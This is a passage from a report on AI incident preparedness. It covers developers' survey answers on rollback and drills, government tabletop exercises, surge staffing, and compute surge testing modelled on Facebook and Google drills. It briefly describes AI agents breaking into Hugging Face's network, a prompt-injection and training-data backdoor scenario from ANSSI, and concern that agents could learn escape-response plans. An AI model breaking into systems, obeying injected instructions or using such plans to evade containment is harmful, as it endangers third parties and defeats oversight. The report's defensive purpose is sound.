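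Meta told the institute that it had substantially implemented its framework, and the reviewers gave it credit for provisions on loss of control. Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks, but the institute doesn't grade them, so there are no survey answers to compare with those of the other companies.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute collected its evidence up to June 3, 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned its questionnaire, and the other four companies did not. The institute asked, among other things, which elements of an emergency response capability each company had in place. The table gives their self-reported answers.

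| Company | Worldwide rollback within 12 hours, tested in past year | Worldwide tightening of safeguards, tested in past year | Full live drill in past year | Plan with trigger, named commander and 24-hour roster | 24-hour contacts with government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Can roll back; did so in 2025 | Can restrict functions; no test mentioned | Not mentioned | Has plans, thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Not mentioned |
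| Anthropic | Links to policies | Links to policies | Links to policies | Links to policies | Links to policies |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | No answer published | No answer published | No answer published | No answer published | No answer published |
| Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | No questionnaire returned | No questionnaire returned | No questionnaire returned | No questionnaire returned | No questionnaire returned |

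Taken at face value, Z.ai's survey answers make it the best prepared of the nine. The institute graded it D- overall, however, and Z.ai said in the same survey that it had not published a safety framework. The answers are compatible, since a company can have a good private emergency plan without a public framework. But nobody outside Z.ai can see the plan or learn what the drill involved.

The answers are also hard to interpret because the institute asked about a "full live emergency response drill/simulation", a phrase as open to interpretation as "full-scale exercise". One company might tick the box after an afternoon of simulated messages, while a more careful one might leave it blank because its live drills had covered only some of the functions.

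To tick the rollback item, a company must be able to return to an earlier model everywhere within 12 hours, and must have tested this in the past year, including on the copies its own staff use. A company that had tested everything except those internal copies could not truthfully tick it. Readers therefore learn very little from a missing tick, and the institute would learn more by asking when the last test took place, what it covered and how long it took.

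As evidence that it can roll back a model, OpenAI told the survey that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. A rollback that affected real customers is in some ways better evidence than a drill. But it took place in April 2025, more than a year before the survey closed, and OpenAI wrote shortly afterwards that the full rollback had taken about 24 hours, twice the survey's 12-hour limit. Engineers had gone slowly to keep the service stable, and they had already reduced the problem by changing the model's standing instructions. They might go faster in an emergency, and a drill could test whether they can finish within 12 hours without breaking something.

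OpenAI described its controls, plans and on-call rotations in some detail but didn't mention a drill, even though the survey included a direct question about one. The omission suggests that OpenAI hadn't held a drill, but doesn't prove it.

Most of the survey is about technical and organisational systems, and only the item on government contacts touches on politics. Technical and political problems need different rehearsals. The Commerce Department's order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 raised both. Engineers can practise switching off a model like that without knowing who would negotiate the scope of the order, who would tell allied governments, or what the chief executive would say to customers. Executives and lawyers could practise those tasks in a tabletop exercise, with a former official playing the department. They would learn more about where they disagree, but not whether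 the model could be withdrawn in time.

### Secrecy and the case for disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to redact or summarise what it discloses about test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. An after-action report is more sensitive than most test results because it may show which alert the staff missed and how long they took to notice, which could help someone planning to steal a model's weights.

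AI agents might also read what developers disclose. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. An agent with internet access, or a model trained on internet text, could find a detailed account of how its developer responds to an escape. It is uncertain how much this would help the agent, but the possibility is a reason to leave out the technical details.

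Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggest that companies prepare after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can later claim legal privilege and keep the reports out of court. This protects a company that has written frankly about its failures, but it can defeat the report's purpose if the lawyers restrict access so tightly that the engineer who has to correct the fault never reads it.

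Outsiders bear much of the risk. The organisations that agents broke into over the summer had no say in how the developers tested their models and could not know whether anyone had practised stopping the agents. The Future of Life Institute notes that some people want external verification of companies' safety pledges instead of self-attestation. Its own survey also relies on self-attestation, and nobody else can check the five ticked boxes that are its most favourable answers.

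There is a similar debate in ordinary cybersecurity. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu proposes that government agencies and critical infrastructure operators share criteria for exercises, because a completed assessment cannot show that an organization is ready. AI developers have no such criteria yet. Shared criteria would make a claim like "we held a full live drill" mean roughly the same thing across companies.

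Developers can also tell one another what went wrong without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing as a continuous exchange for collective learning and prevention. If one company found in a drill that its shutdown command missed agents running on a supplier's machines, its competitors could check their own shutdown commands the same week. Customers, insurers and potential victims, however, would be no better informed.

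The most serious objection to publishing results is that publication could make the exercises worse. If journalists and competitors seize on every failure, managers will choose scenarios that their teams are sure to pass. Having an outside observer pick the scenario, or at least report how difficult it was, would reduce that temptation. Publishing the faults a company has corrected alongside the ones it found would also help, because a drill that led to repairs would then look more impressive than one that found nothing.

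Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to technical detail, so a developer could omit that and still give a useful account. The imaginary company that rehearsed its overnight withdrawal could publish the date, say that it tested the rollback on live traffic in four regions and simulated the calls to government, and report that the records team missed its three-hour limit by 90 minutes because two functions relied on the same employee. It could add that it had trained a second person and would repeat that part of the rehearsal within a month. This account would give customers more information than OpenAI or Anthropic gave the institute, while revealing almost nothing useful to a thief.

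## AI incident exercises run by governments and research institutes

Governments and research institutes have published more about their AI exercises than developers have about theirs. Almost all of the government and institute exercises are tabletops or games. Developers have sent staff to join the discussions, starting with an exercise near Washington in June 2024, but no public account describes an exercise in which a developer's staff worked on the company's live systems.

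### Finding out whom to call

The US cybersecurity agency CISA organised the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. On June 13, 2024, more than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The participants CISA named include OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, several firms that sell security for AI, the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice. Google and Anthropic are not on the list, which ends with "other leading technology firms".

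The group worked through a simulated cyberattack on a system that uses AI and tested their organisations' procedures for sharing information. CISA didn't reveal the details of the attack at the time. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Clayton Romans, an associate director at the agency, says that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and that the companies learned whom to contact in government.

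A list of contacts is a modest but useful result for four hours of 50 experts' time. When a model broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, a list would have given the company someone to ask at each of the likely developers, though it would not have identified whose model it was. Such lists go out of date quickly. A partial drill could check one in an hour by calling every number on a Sunday and counting the people who answer.

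CISA held its second exercise later in 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Scale AI counted more than 90 experts, including some from the financial sector. By then CISA had drafted a playbook on how companies and governments should work together in an AI security incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the second exercise tested this draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems.

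Giving participants a draft playbook is a good way to run a tabletop exercise because it can show which steps need rewriting. In a simulated attack, for example, a bank's staff might reach a step and be unable to tell whether to call the model's developer, CISA or their own regulator. An open discussion of the same attack might produce only general agreement that communication matters, without identifying the unclear step.

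CISA published the playbook in January 2025, credited about 150 specialists across the two exercises with shaping it, and promised regular updates. It has also put the scenarios online for others to use. So the exercises led to changes, which many don't. However, CISA's announcement doesn't identify which instructions participants found unclear or impractical, so other agencies writing their own playbooks can't learn from the mistakes in the draft.

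France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote a more complicated scenario for an exercise at the AI Action Summit on February 11, 2025. Its briefing for the facilitators, *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes a fictional supplier that has two products and faces two sets of attackers. One product is an open-source model that summarises emails and searches documents. After researchers publish a flaw in it, opportunistic attackers use prompt injection to extract confidential files from several companies, including a financial firm called Novatrade Capital.

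The supplier also sells a model that analyzes security camera video. A state-sponsored group broke into the supplier long before and poisoned the model's training data so that it behaves erratically when a particular symbol appears on camera. When the attackers show the symbol at an airport, the model raises a false alarm and the airport evacuates.

The two attacks reach the supplier on the same afternoon. Its staff would have to work out whether they were facing one attacker or two, and they could easily focus on the public, embarrassing leak while the more dangerous intruder is still inside. The airport's staff see an alarm about a physical threat and have no obvious reason to call an AI company. The briefing predates the exercise, so it covers what ANSSI wanted to test but not how the players did.

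### When attacks become a national crisis

Knowing whom to call in an incident is of little use if officials can't agree that it is time to call. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which European officials had this problem. RAND Europe, an arm of the research institute RAND, developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They held one exercise in Germany, one in the Netherlands and one in France.

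In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played the members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks on a huge scale. Their government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor openly released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The ministers had been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but nobody could withdraw the new model.

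The officials disagreed about when such attacks stop being a routine problem for security agencies and become a national crisis. Without an agreed trigger, they debated what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. A trigger is hard to define because criminals attack companies and hospitals every day, and AI might multiply the attacks without making any single one remarkable.

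One priority from the sessions was therefore to agree on thresholds in advance. A useful threshold has to describe something officials can observe early, such as "three hospitals in different regions have diverted ambulances within 24 hours". Vaguer wording, such as "a serious increase in AI-enabled attacks", would lead to the same argument again. A government could test its wording cheaply by giving a new group the FlowGPT scenario and the proposed threshold, then seeing whether they declare a crisis sooner.

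The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer told them. They wanted independent experts who could evaluate a model, and regular channels for developers to share information with the government. They suggested that public funding and procurement could give governments some leverage over developers. National agencies lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so the players couldn't decide which to protect first.

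Players argued over whether to share intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies or with many countries, including potential adversaries, and found no obvious answer. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Players were closer to agreement on public communication, finding specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad warning or silence.

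These findings deserve some weight because the players were real officials from the countries concerned. If 15 of them can't agree on whether they face a crisis while sitting in a quiet room with a written briefing, they will probably not find it easier during a real incident with conflicting reports. We would have learned much less from a smooth session, because the facilitator had already established what was happening.

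### RAND's games about advanced AI

RAND's American researchers use a similar method for crises further from current experience. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and academics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format of RAND's exercises. Each scenario is an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI may be heading. Players act as senior government officials, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through the problem. RAND repeats each scenario with different people to see what recurs.

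Two of the scenarios resemble incidents that a developer might have to handle. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a crisis involving a loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic.

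RAND ran its Societal Warfare scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, in two-hour sessions. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, the players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, who played the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

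The players struggled to work out who was responsible soon enough to respond. The scenario mixed protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and sabotage, which different agencies would normally handle. State and local officials might encounter an incident first, without clear channels to the federal government or much understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND recommends naming in advance who leads when a campaign crosses jurisdictions, writing incident playbooks and forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

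Seven runs are better than one because a single forceful player can't decide the overall result. Note-takers also used the same template each time, which makes the discussions easier to compare. But all seven groups played the same scenario, which was deliberately written to make the attackers hard to identify, so the players' difficulty in identifying them is partly a result of the script. The recommendation about who should lead is better supported, because the players looked for a clear answer in the existing arrangements and didn't find one.

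The choice of players also matters. A former official may remember which department would object to an order and why, while a law student may notice a missing legal power but would have to guess how a cabinet secretary would behave. A government can learn from RAND's games which questions it hasn't answered, whoever is playing, but the games are weaker evidence of how quickly or how well the real committee would answer them.

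Some games have little to do with incident response. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore how competition over AI might develop. Facilitators noticed that races between the players were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These lessons are about strategy and would not prepare players to take a misbehaving model offline.

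### Time in a game and time in an emergency

None of the AI incident exercises run by CISA, ANSSI or RAND has produced a published time for stopping a real model, restoring a real system or saving the logs. In a tabletop exercise, a minister can order a developer to withdraw a model and the facilitator can announce within a few seconds that it is gone, whereas OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day.

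Officials who have only taken part in discussions may therefore make plans that depend on technical steps nobody has timed. For example, a cabinet might wait for more evidence before ordering a withdrawal because it believes the withdrawal will take an hour, and then act too late because it takes a day.

An organiser could fix this without risking a service that customers use by having engineers at a developer carry out the withdrawal on a copy of the system while the officials talk. The facilitator would report the engineers' progress to the players as it happened. If the engineers got stuck for three hours, the players would have to deal with a three-hour delay. A time measured on a copy is still much better than a facilitator's guess. This arrangement would also let the developer's staff practise more than answering questions from officials.

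### What NIST and China ask for

People had been asking governments to go further for some time. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the US government write response plans for specific AI emergencies, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, hold regular drills to test whether its systems would work in a real crisis, and revise the plans based on the results. They also proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. This would be easy to drill, since a tester could phone in with a confusing report.

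NIST's workshop on AI incident management, held on May 14, 2026 with more than 400 participants, was a conference, not an exercise. NIST's published agenda listed speakers from Google's crisis response team, the security company CrowdStrike and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into two months later, had someone on the panel about roles and responsibilities in the era of AI agents.

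ExecutiveGov reports that recommendations at the workshop included tabletop exercises on AI agent failures. NIST plans to set up a community of organisations interested in managing AI incidents, but set no deadlines. MeriTalk notes that this group could use tabletop exercises to decide which gaps in official guidance matter most.

Participants also noted that the evidence in an incident may belong to a model provider, a cloud company or a reseller, and that the customer's contract may not oblige any of them to hand it over. This problem would make a good exercise scenario. The workshop pointed to a need for contract clauses on notification, evidence and audits. A customer could test its clauses by asking each supplier for one day's logs and recording how long they take to arrive. Some of the logs will contain private information, so the test would also give lawyers on both sides practice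 in handling these requests.

China has added AI to its general emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

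TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and they ask companies to prepare for incidents, act quickly and assess their response afterwards.

The European officials could have used something like those four levels. Severity levels for one company's service give the company and the government a shared vocabulary when they first speak, although they are not the same as triggers for a national crisis. A drill could check whether the company and the government use the levels in the same way, by giving both the same description of an incident and comparing the levels they choose.

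Zhang and colleagues still consider China's emergency preparedness for AI underdeveloped. To improve it, they propose requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. They compare these requirements to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Exercises, like fire escapes, are for emergencies that prevention fails to stop, so a Chinese developer would still need to practise its response about as much under the proposal. No Chinese exercise for an AI emergency has a public after-action report comparable to RAND's.

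The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and finds that emergency response and cross-border exercises are among the areas with the most evident gaps. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses. Because the review relies on public information, a country that holds exercises in secret would look unprepared. However, cross-border exercises are harder to keep secret, and they can't help countries that weren't invited.

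### Calling up outside experts

The officials in the European exercises wanted experts who could judge a model independently. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and its coauthors, examines how the US government could bring in such experts quickly. The report, available from the legal research institute LawAI, covers surge capacity in staff, not compute. Most of the relevant specialists work outside government, and keeping hundreds of them permanently on the federal payroll would be very expensive.

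Hiring AI experts during a crisis would take too long. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, while by the paper's estimate the government may need people within days or weeks. A secret clearance typically takes several months, and a top secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. People who aren't US citizens generally can't get either, which rules out a large share of AI experts in the country.

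One federal law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but not from for-profit companies, which employ many of the people they would want. Agencies can hire outside consultants, but not for work that regular employees already do. Many specialists at AI companies also own shares or options that would create a conflict of interest, and they won't want to sell them for a few weeks of public service. Their employers may refuse to release them during a crisis, when the companies most need their own experts.

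The paper makes six recommendations, which include listing the experts that agencies already have, speeding up clearances and signing "zero-hour" contracts that keep specialists on retainer. The most ambitious is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would be vetted and cleared in advance, serve for short periods, and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would also train together regularly so that they already knew each other when an emergency came.

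A roster like this can list many more people than would be available in a crisis. Suppose it has 80 names and the crisis begins at a developer that employs 20 of them. Those 20 are busy, and they shouldn't investigate their own employer anyway. Of the other 60, perhaps 40 answer within a day, and their employers release 25. If the task is to analyse logs from AI agents, maybe six of the 25 know how. These numbers are invented, and an agency would need to try calling its reservists to get better ones.

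The first drill could therefore be an unannounced call-out. Organisers would message everyone on the roster on an ordinary weekday evening, say that it is an exercise, and record who answers, who could leave work the next morning and whose clearance has lapsed. They could repeat it a few months later with a different company as the site of the crisis. Two agencies should send their calls at the same time, since the paper warns that agencies might compete for the same people.

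A longer drill would bring ten of the reservists to a secure office to investigate an old incident. Getting them passes, computer accounts and readable logs might take longer than the analysis. Meanwhile, senior lawyers could use a tabletop exercise to settle which shareholdings disqualify someone and who can grant an exception. They should do this early, because the answers will probably shorten the roster.

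## Compute surge capacity and how it is tested

Outside experts and the developer's own staff both need machines to run a model while they investigate it. How many chips the company can free for them, and how soon, depends on its software, contracts and people, as well as on how many chips it has in total.

### Where the extra chips come from

The quickest source is a reserve of chips that a company keeps idle for emergencies, but it is also the most expensive to maintain. Meta (2023) describes adding enough spare capacity for its other data centre regions to absorb the traffic if one region fails. But operators tend to find other work for spare machines, and they try to keep as few of them as they can. *PIMS*, by Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, describes how Meta maintains its whole fleet with a minimal capacity buffer. A company that tries to minimise its spare capacity probably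 won't leave thousands of AI chips unused for an incident that may never happen.

Network layout can also prevent a developer from using its spare chips for a large job. Chips that share a large job exchange data constantly and need a fast connection to one another. If a developer has 2,000 spare chips, with only 20 in each of 100 halls, it can run many small jobs on them but no large one.

Most developers will therefore have to interrupt less urgent jobs. This works well if the jobs save checkpoints, copies of their state from which they can resume. Stopping a job on 4,000 chips that last saved five hours ago loses 20,000 chip-hours of work, unless the job can save again first. Some jobs never save at all. Researchers who know that low-priority jobs get interrupted also have a reason to label their own jobs as important.

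Taking over a cluster that is training a new model frees the largest block of closely connected chips. But the cluster may have a poor connection to the outside world, which makes it better for analysing logs or retraining a model than for answering customers. It also needs security clearance for the new work, because a cluster approved for experiments may not be approved for customers' data or the weights of the company's best model. After a break-in, investigators may also want machines without internet access. Security staff can approve a cluster for these uses in advance, but they will struggle to do it properly in an hour.

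The remaining option is to rent. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reports that large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories. Smaller customers must compete for the rest, and even a big laboratory's contract may not guarantee any capacity beyond what it already uses. A new company, National Compute, is pooling capacity from several providers so that customers can pay for what they use. It has 750 megawatts so far and aims to reach 2 gigawatts by 2030.

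A pool like that includes Nvidia and AMD chips as well as Google's TPUs. Engineers who have tuned a model for one type may need days or weeks to make it run well on another. Renting also means sending the weights to someone else's data center, which a developer responding to an attempted theft may reasonably refuse to do.

### Two calculations

For each pool of chips, a developer can estimate how much it could really use:

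Usable surge = size of pool × interruptible share × compatible share × restart success

The interruptible share is the part whose current jobs can stop. The compatible share is the part of those chips with the right type, memory, network, software and clearance for the urgent task. Restart success is the fraction of the remaining chips that come up and work. With illustrative numbers for a fleet of 60,000 chips:

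60,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24,300

So the company can use about 40% of its fleet, even though two of the three shares are 90%. Raising restart success to 100% would add 2,700 chips, while raising the interruptible share from 50% to 60% would add 4,860, so the company should probably spend its next month making more jobs save checkpoints.

A developer with several pools of surge compute can add up the results for each pool, provided it doesn't count the same machines twice. It might list both its cloud supplier's emergency capacity and a rental marketplace without realising that the marketplace resells the supplier's spare chips.

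The other calculation breaks time to capacity into steps:

Time to capacity = decision + saving and stopping jobs + rescheduling + loading models + checking

In this formula, the decision term covers the time between the incident commander's decision to surge and an approved list of jobs to stop. Again with illustrative numbers:

30 + 10 + 20 + 45 + 60 = 165 minutes

Some of these steps can overlap. The total would be shorter if engineers loaded models onto the first free servers while other jobs were still stopping, but they can't do anything until they have the list. If only one executive can stop the company's main training run and it takes three hours to reach her, the total rises to 315 minutes, and faster storage or better software won't bring it back down.

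Checking is the longest step and the one people are most likely to skip under pressure. It includes confirming that the model gives correct answers on the new machines, investigators can open the data they need, and monitoring works. Without these checks, a company may report 24,300 chips as ready when a tenth of them are producing incorrect output.

### What a test on 5% of the fleet can measure

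A developer will usually test the formula on a small part of its fleet, because a full-scale test would stop half of the company's work. A test on 5% of the fleet would begin with 3,000 of the 60,000 chips and, if the estimates are right, end with 1,215 usable ones. It would measure some of the formula's terms well but provide very little information about others.

| Term | What a 5% test measures | What appears only at full size |
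|---|---|---|
| Interruptible share | Whether the sampled jobs stop and later resume | Whether owners of the largest jobs agree to stop them |
| Compatible share | Chip type, memory, software and permissions on the sampled machines | Whether enough closely connected chips are free together |
| Restart success | How often a single server starts properly | Whether one job across thousands of servers starts |
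| Decision | How fast duty staff issue the order | How long leaders take to choose which customers and projects lose out |
| Saving and stopping | How long one job takes to save its state | The delay when thousands of jobs write to shared storage |
| Rescheduling | Whether the commands work | How the scheduler copes with thousands of displaced jobs |
| Loading models | How long one server takes | The delay when every server reads from the same storage |
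| Checking | Whether the checks catch known faults | Faults under full load, and whether there are enough people to check |

A small test can greatly underestimate how long a full-size surge takes. Suppose shared storage limits how fast servers can load the model, and loading takes 45 minutes when all the servers are used. With 5% of the servers, loading would take just over two minutes, or as long as one server needs on its own if that is longer. A company that put the test result in its response plan would expect its chips to be ready about 40 minutes too early.

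Restart success can mislead in the same way. Suppose each eight-chip server has a 99.9% chance of starting properly, and a job needs all of its servers. A job on 1,215 chips uses about 152 servers and starts at the first attempt 86% of the time. A job on all 24,300 chips uses about 3,038 servers and starts at the first attempt 5% of the time. Engineers keep spare servers to replace faulty ones, but replacement takes time, and the small test would show little of that delay. If the urgent task consists of thousands of separate jobs, such as reading transcripts, a faulty server affects only its own share of the work, and the small test is a much better guide.

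How the company picks its 5% also matters. If it asks for volunteers, it will mostly get teams whose jobs are easy to interrupt. A random sample would give a fairer estimate of the interruptible share, but a few enormous jobs can occupy much of the fleet, and a small sample may miss all of them.

### Live load tests at Facebook

Large internet services have faced the same problem for years. Facebook's engineers wanted to know how much traffic a data centre could carry, but they doubted they could find out by simulation because user behaviour and software changed constantly.

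*Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a system of the same name that tests machines at Facebook by sending them extra live traffic. It works in a feedback loop, monitoring users' experience and system health between one shift of traffic and the next. Facebook's network already used adjustable weights to divide requests among regions, clusters and servers. To test a cluster, for example, Kraken raises its weight, which moves users' requests to it from other clusters.

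According to acolyer's (2016) summary of the paper, Kraken starts by raising the load about 15% at a time. As the system approaches its limits, Kraken reduces the steps to as little as 1% to measure the maximum load more precisely. In one test, it checked the cluster's health every five minutes, and each change in load took about two minutes to show its effect. Kraken mainly monitors the rate of fatal errors and the response time that 99% of requests stay below, and it stops the test when any measure reaches its preset limit.

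Facebook's first tests stopped at about 70% of the capacity its engineers had calculated. After they fixed a series of bottlenecks, without buying any machines, tests routinely exceeded 90%. In one example, a cluster reached only 75% against a target of 93%, with servers spending more and more time waiting for replies from a cache, a store of frequently used data. This is good evidence that an untested estimate of surge capacity can be badly wrong, at least for web services.

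Testing one part at a time may not be enough. Kehoe's *TrafficShift* explains that LinkedIn stress-tested individual services with artificial load but still lacked confidence in what a whole data centre could handle, so it began shifting live traffic across the entire site. Facebook later tested at both levels. Its *Live Traffic Load-Testing* describes a framework that measures the maximum load of a single service and separately verifies a product's capacity across a region.

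### Emptying a data centre

Kraken fills machines with traffic, whereas Facebook's Maelstrom moves all the traffic out of a failing data centre and into healthy ones. A developer that takes over a training cluster must similarly clear many machines in the right order without breaking whatever depends on them.

*Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes a system of the same name. Operators use it to start a runbook, a list of tasks such as redirecting requests, restarting programs and moving data. The runbook records which tasks must finish before others can begin. For instance, a web service must stop sending requests to a database before anyone removes the database. Maelstrom runs independent tasks at the same time and slows down if any data centre looks unhealthy. It also alerts an operator when a task takes unusually long compared with earlier tests and incidents.

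The engineers practise with drain tests, in which Maelstrom empties a working data centre as if it were failing. They run several a week at different times of day and choose a data centre that hasn't been tested recently. Users aren't supposed to notice. The first drain tests covered only the web servers, took more than ten hours and had many interruptions. Four years later, Maelstrom could drain hundreds of services automatically and had helped with more than 100 real failures.

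In one of those failures, Maelstrom moved web traffic out of a data centre in 10 minutes, all user-facing traffic in 40 and everything else in 110. Moving one service at a time would have taken about six times as long. Web traffic also takes about 10 minutes to move in drain tests, so in this case the drill time was a good predictor of the emergency time. Few AI developers could make that comparison today, because they have published neither drill times nor emergency times.

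Drain tests also exposed undocumented dependencies. In one test, engineers returned web traffic to a data centre while a service that the traffic depended on was still switched off. Errors rose with the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service. The engineers had already looked for such dependencies using questionnaires and network traffic traces, and they found drain tests more reliable than the traces.

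Returning machines to their original work can be harder than reassigning them. Restoring the web traffic took 50 minutes, five times as long as draining it, because the returning servers had empty caches and would have overloaded the systems behind them if traffic had returned faster. After another incident, a storage system working through its backlog copied data at more than ten times its usual rate, which filled the network and delayed other services. Thousands of interrupted training jobs reloading their checkpoints at once could cause similar problems for an AI developer, so a surge test should continue until the original jobs are running again.

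Besides drain tests, Facebook ran quarterly storm tests, which cut a data centre off completely, stopping even the internal traffic and data copying that continue during an ordinary drain. These tests still covered only the failures someone had thought of, and Facebook had never run one in which its whole internal network failed, as happened in October 2021.

By 2022 the company, now called Meta, had begun to worry that a European electricity supplier might ask it to cut a region's power use by 50% to 100% at short notice. Meta had disconnected regions in exercises for years but had never switched off a fully working one and restarted it. To practise this, it devised an exercise called a Power Storm, beginning with a small region. In the first version, the program that manages all the other programs also responded to the shutdown signal and stopped before it had finished closing down the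 services. Meta has since repeated the exercise regularly in full-scale regions.

Meta also planned for losing two regions at once. Its services would switch off less important features, delay jobs that can wait and, as a last resort, refuse some requests. Meta chose this over buying more spare capacity, partly because new machines would take too long to arrive. It measures in production how much capacity each step saves. To limit the effect on users, it mostly runs small tests and extrapolates from them, but it has also disconnected two regions at once to test the whole plan.

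### Google's earthquake

The people who approve a surge can delay it as much as the software can. Google tests both the people and the software in DiRT, its programme of deliberate failures, which grew from role-playing exercises into a company-wide event lasting several days. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes a simulated earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, for which Google took down a data centre there and disconnected its Mountain View headquarters.

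Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their desktop computers, but these were at the headquarters and therefore also cut off. The outage also broke the systems that check passwords, which locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the earthquake had disabled. An internal system for approving decisions moved to another site successfully but was useless there because all of the important approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could appoint others.

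In another test, a data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and needed a large amount of diesel. Staff didn't know where to find the company's process for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-figure cost on a personal credit card. An AI developer that plans to rent chips in an emergency should test the purchase at night with its usual approvers unavailable, perhaps by renting 100 chips for an hour.

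Repeating the DiRT exercise also exposed a capacity limit that the first drill could not have revealed. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next one, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40.

These events occupy hundreds of staff and have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. *Weathering the Unexpected* therefore recommends testing routine jobs, such as moving a single service to a backup, throughout the year and saving the big event for complicated scenarios and connections between teams. A team that knows its service will fail a test can declare the failure in advance and avoid the outage, but no team can skip a test by declaring that it would pass.

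### From web services to AI clusters

Serving an AI model to customers is much like serving a website. Requests arrive separately, and a developer can send them to another group of machines that has the model loaded, so Kraken's method would carry over fairly directly. A developer could send a growing share of live requests to one group of chips, watch delays and errors, and measure how many customers the group can serve. It would also have to track the length of requests, since one long document can take as much computing as hundreds of short questions.

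The bigger difference is loading the model. A web server can start almost immediately, but a server for a large model may first have to read a terabyte or more of weights. *BlitzScale*, a 2025 system for expanding AI services quickly, avoids some of this delay by having new servers copy the weights from servers already running the model, so the number of possible sources grows during the surge. This could make a large surge much less dependent on shared storage, but a company would want to test it at a realistic size because the copying uses a network that other jobs also need.

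A training job may occupy thousands of chips for months and, unlike a website, can be stopped by a single faulty chip. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that a job on eight chips ran for about 48 days on average before a hardware failure, while one on 1,024 chips ran for about eight hours. An afternoon's surge test on a few hundred chips will therefore probably have no failures, even if a real surge on many more chips might have one every hour.

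Developers get a lot of practice recovering from these failures. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a job on 9,600 chips had spent 97% of three months doing useful training. Part of its method is to keep a few spare machines with the software already running, so that they can quickly replace faulty ones. This experience should help with two terms of the time formula, saving jobs and restarting them. It helps less with the decision to stop a job, because a broken chip stops without anyone having to approve it.

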